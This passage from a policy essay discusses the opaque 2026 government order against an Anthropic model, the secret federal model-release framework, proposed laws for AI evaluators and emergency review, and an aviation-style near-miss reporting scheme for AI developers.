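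At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, said the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks". S&P Global (2026) reports that when pressed on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler said that job belonged to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). No other department had to review the decision.

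According to Anthropic, CAISI later tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That finding is hard to reconcile with an emergency serious enough to shut down the model, but it is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view. The commerce secretary, who had signed the order, can also dismiss CAISI's leaders at will.

The government may have had good reasons that it could not make public. Even the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that opposes the administration's approach, accepts in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the action may have been legitimate. But the Pentagon had been fighting Anthropic since early in the year over limits on how the military could use its models. Without a published finding, outsiders couldn't tell whether the order was justified or vindictive.

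The courts were a possible but slow check on the order. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on the idea that letting a foreigner use a model on an American server counts as exporting it. The order also relied on a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, yet applied to foreigners everywhere. A customer sued on 23 June, when both models had already been offline for 11 days.

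METR can see a great deal at Anthropic but can't make the company do anything. In June, by contrast, the Commerce Department could make Anthropic withdraw a product within hours on evidence that nobody else could examine. Rasser argues that creating an evaluator and creating the authority to act on its findings are separate problems, and that Congress needs to solve both.

The secrecy outlasted the order. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. The same day, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said that nobody, apparently including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. The administration finished a "voluntary" framework for reviewing new models on 1 August but did not publish it. A month later, the non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the details, according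 to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). The framework was still secret in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

The events of June suggest that an alarmed government will use whatever powers it already has. They don't show what a government would do after a disaster, because none had happened. Saif Khan, a former technology adviser in the Biden administration, said that officials had dismissed the risks and so had not hired the experts they needed, which left them with an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" (PYMNTS).

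### Draft laws and trained evaluators

People on both sides of the debate have reason to draft laws and train evaluators before a crisis.

Rasser's plan responds directly to June. Congress would create a review agency with fixed terms for its leaders and public funding instead of industry fees. The agency would normally have 30 days to review a model before release. In an emergency, it would have 72 hours to check a specific claim. It could then impose a temporary remedy, ranging from a software fix to a full restriction, but the order would lapse unless the agency published written findings within 30 days. If this system had existed in June, the agency would have tested Amazon's claim over a weekend and might well have asked for a better filter while Fable 5 stayed online.

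The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would instead license independent verification organisations to judge whether developers' safety measures keep catastrophic risks within acceptable limits. Freedman and Hadfield hope this would create a market for evaluators and give insurers something to rely on. But licensing doesn't settle who chooses and pays the verifier, and licensed financial auditors are still chosen and paid by the companies they audit. Reformers could improve the bill's terms on this while it is still a draft and few people are fighting over them.

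Either law would need people able to do the work. According to Rasser, CAISI has about 30 staff and has received roughly $30 million in total since 2024, about a tenth of what its British counterpart spends. It has still carried out more than 40 evaluations. CEPA, a think tank, says Britain's AI Security Institute published its assessment of an earlier Mythos model within a week of getting access, and recommends turning to the institute in the next crisis. The institute can't force a company to act on its findings, but a government that had to decide quickly could at least consult people who had evaluated models before.

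### Investigators and near-miss reports

Investigators need some power to begin work without an invitation. OpenAI let outsiders examine the Hugging Face attack, but no law required it to, as Platformer notes. LawAI, a legal research group, wants companies to be required to report incidents and the government to be able to investigate serious ones. It wants both arrangements in place before the next major incident. The NTSB already works this way in aviation.

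Near misses need a less punitive reporting system, because often only the people who made the mistake know it happened. The best-known model, NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, began in 1976, also after a crash. In December 1974, a Trans World Airlines (TWA) jet hit a Virginia hillside on its way into Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

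The FAA set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to an agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which could not punish them, took over the reports. A pilot, controller or mechanic describes what happened, and NASA's analysts may call back with questions before removing the names. They then warn the FAA and the industry about urgent hazards and add the anonymous report to a public database. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within 10 days, but not for accidents or crimes.

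AI developers could use something similar. Anthropic checked its own records only after OpenAI's public disclosure, so a routine way of sharing near misses might have prompted it to look months earlier. An engineer might be more willing to describe a failed safeguard to a neutral body than to a regulator or a journalist.

Anonymity would be harder to protect than in aviation, where thousands of crews fly similar aircraft. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a detailed account of an unusual failure could reveal which company it came from. The body receiving the reports might have to publish some late or combine several into one general warning. It would also need to leave serious incidents to compulsory reporting, so that a company couldn't use a confidential report to hide a real break-in.
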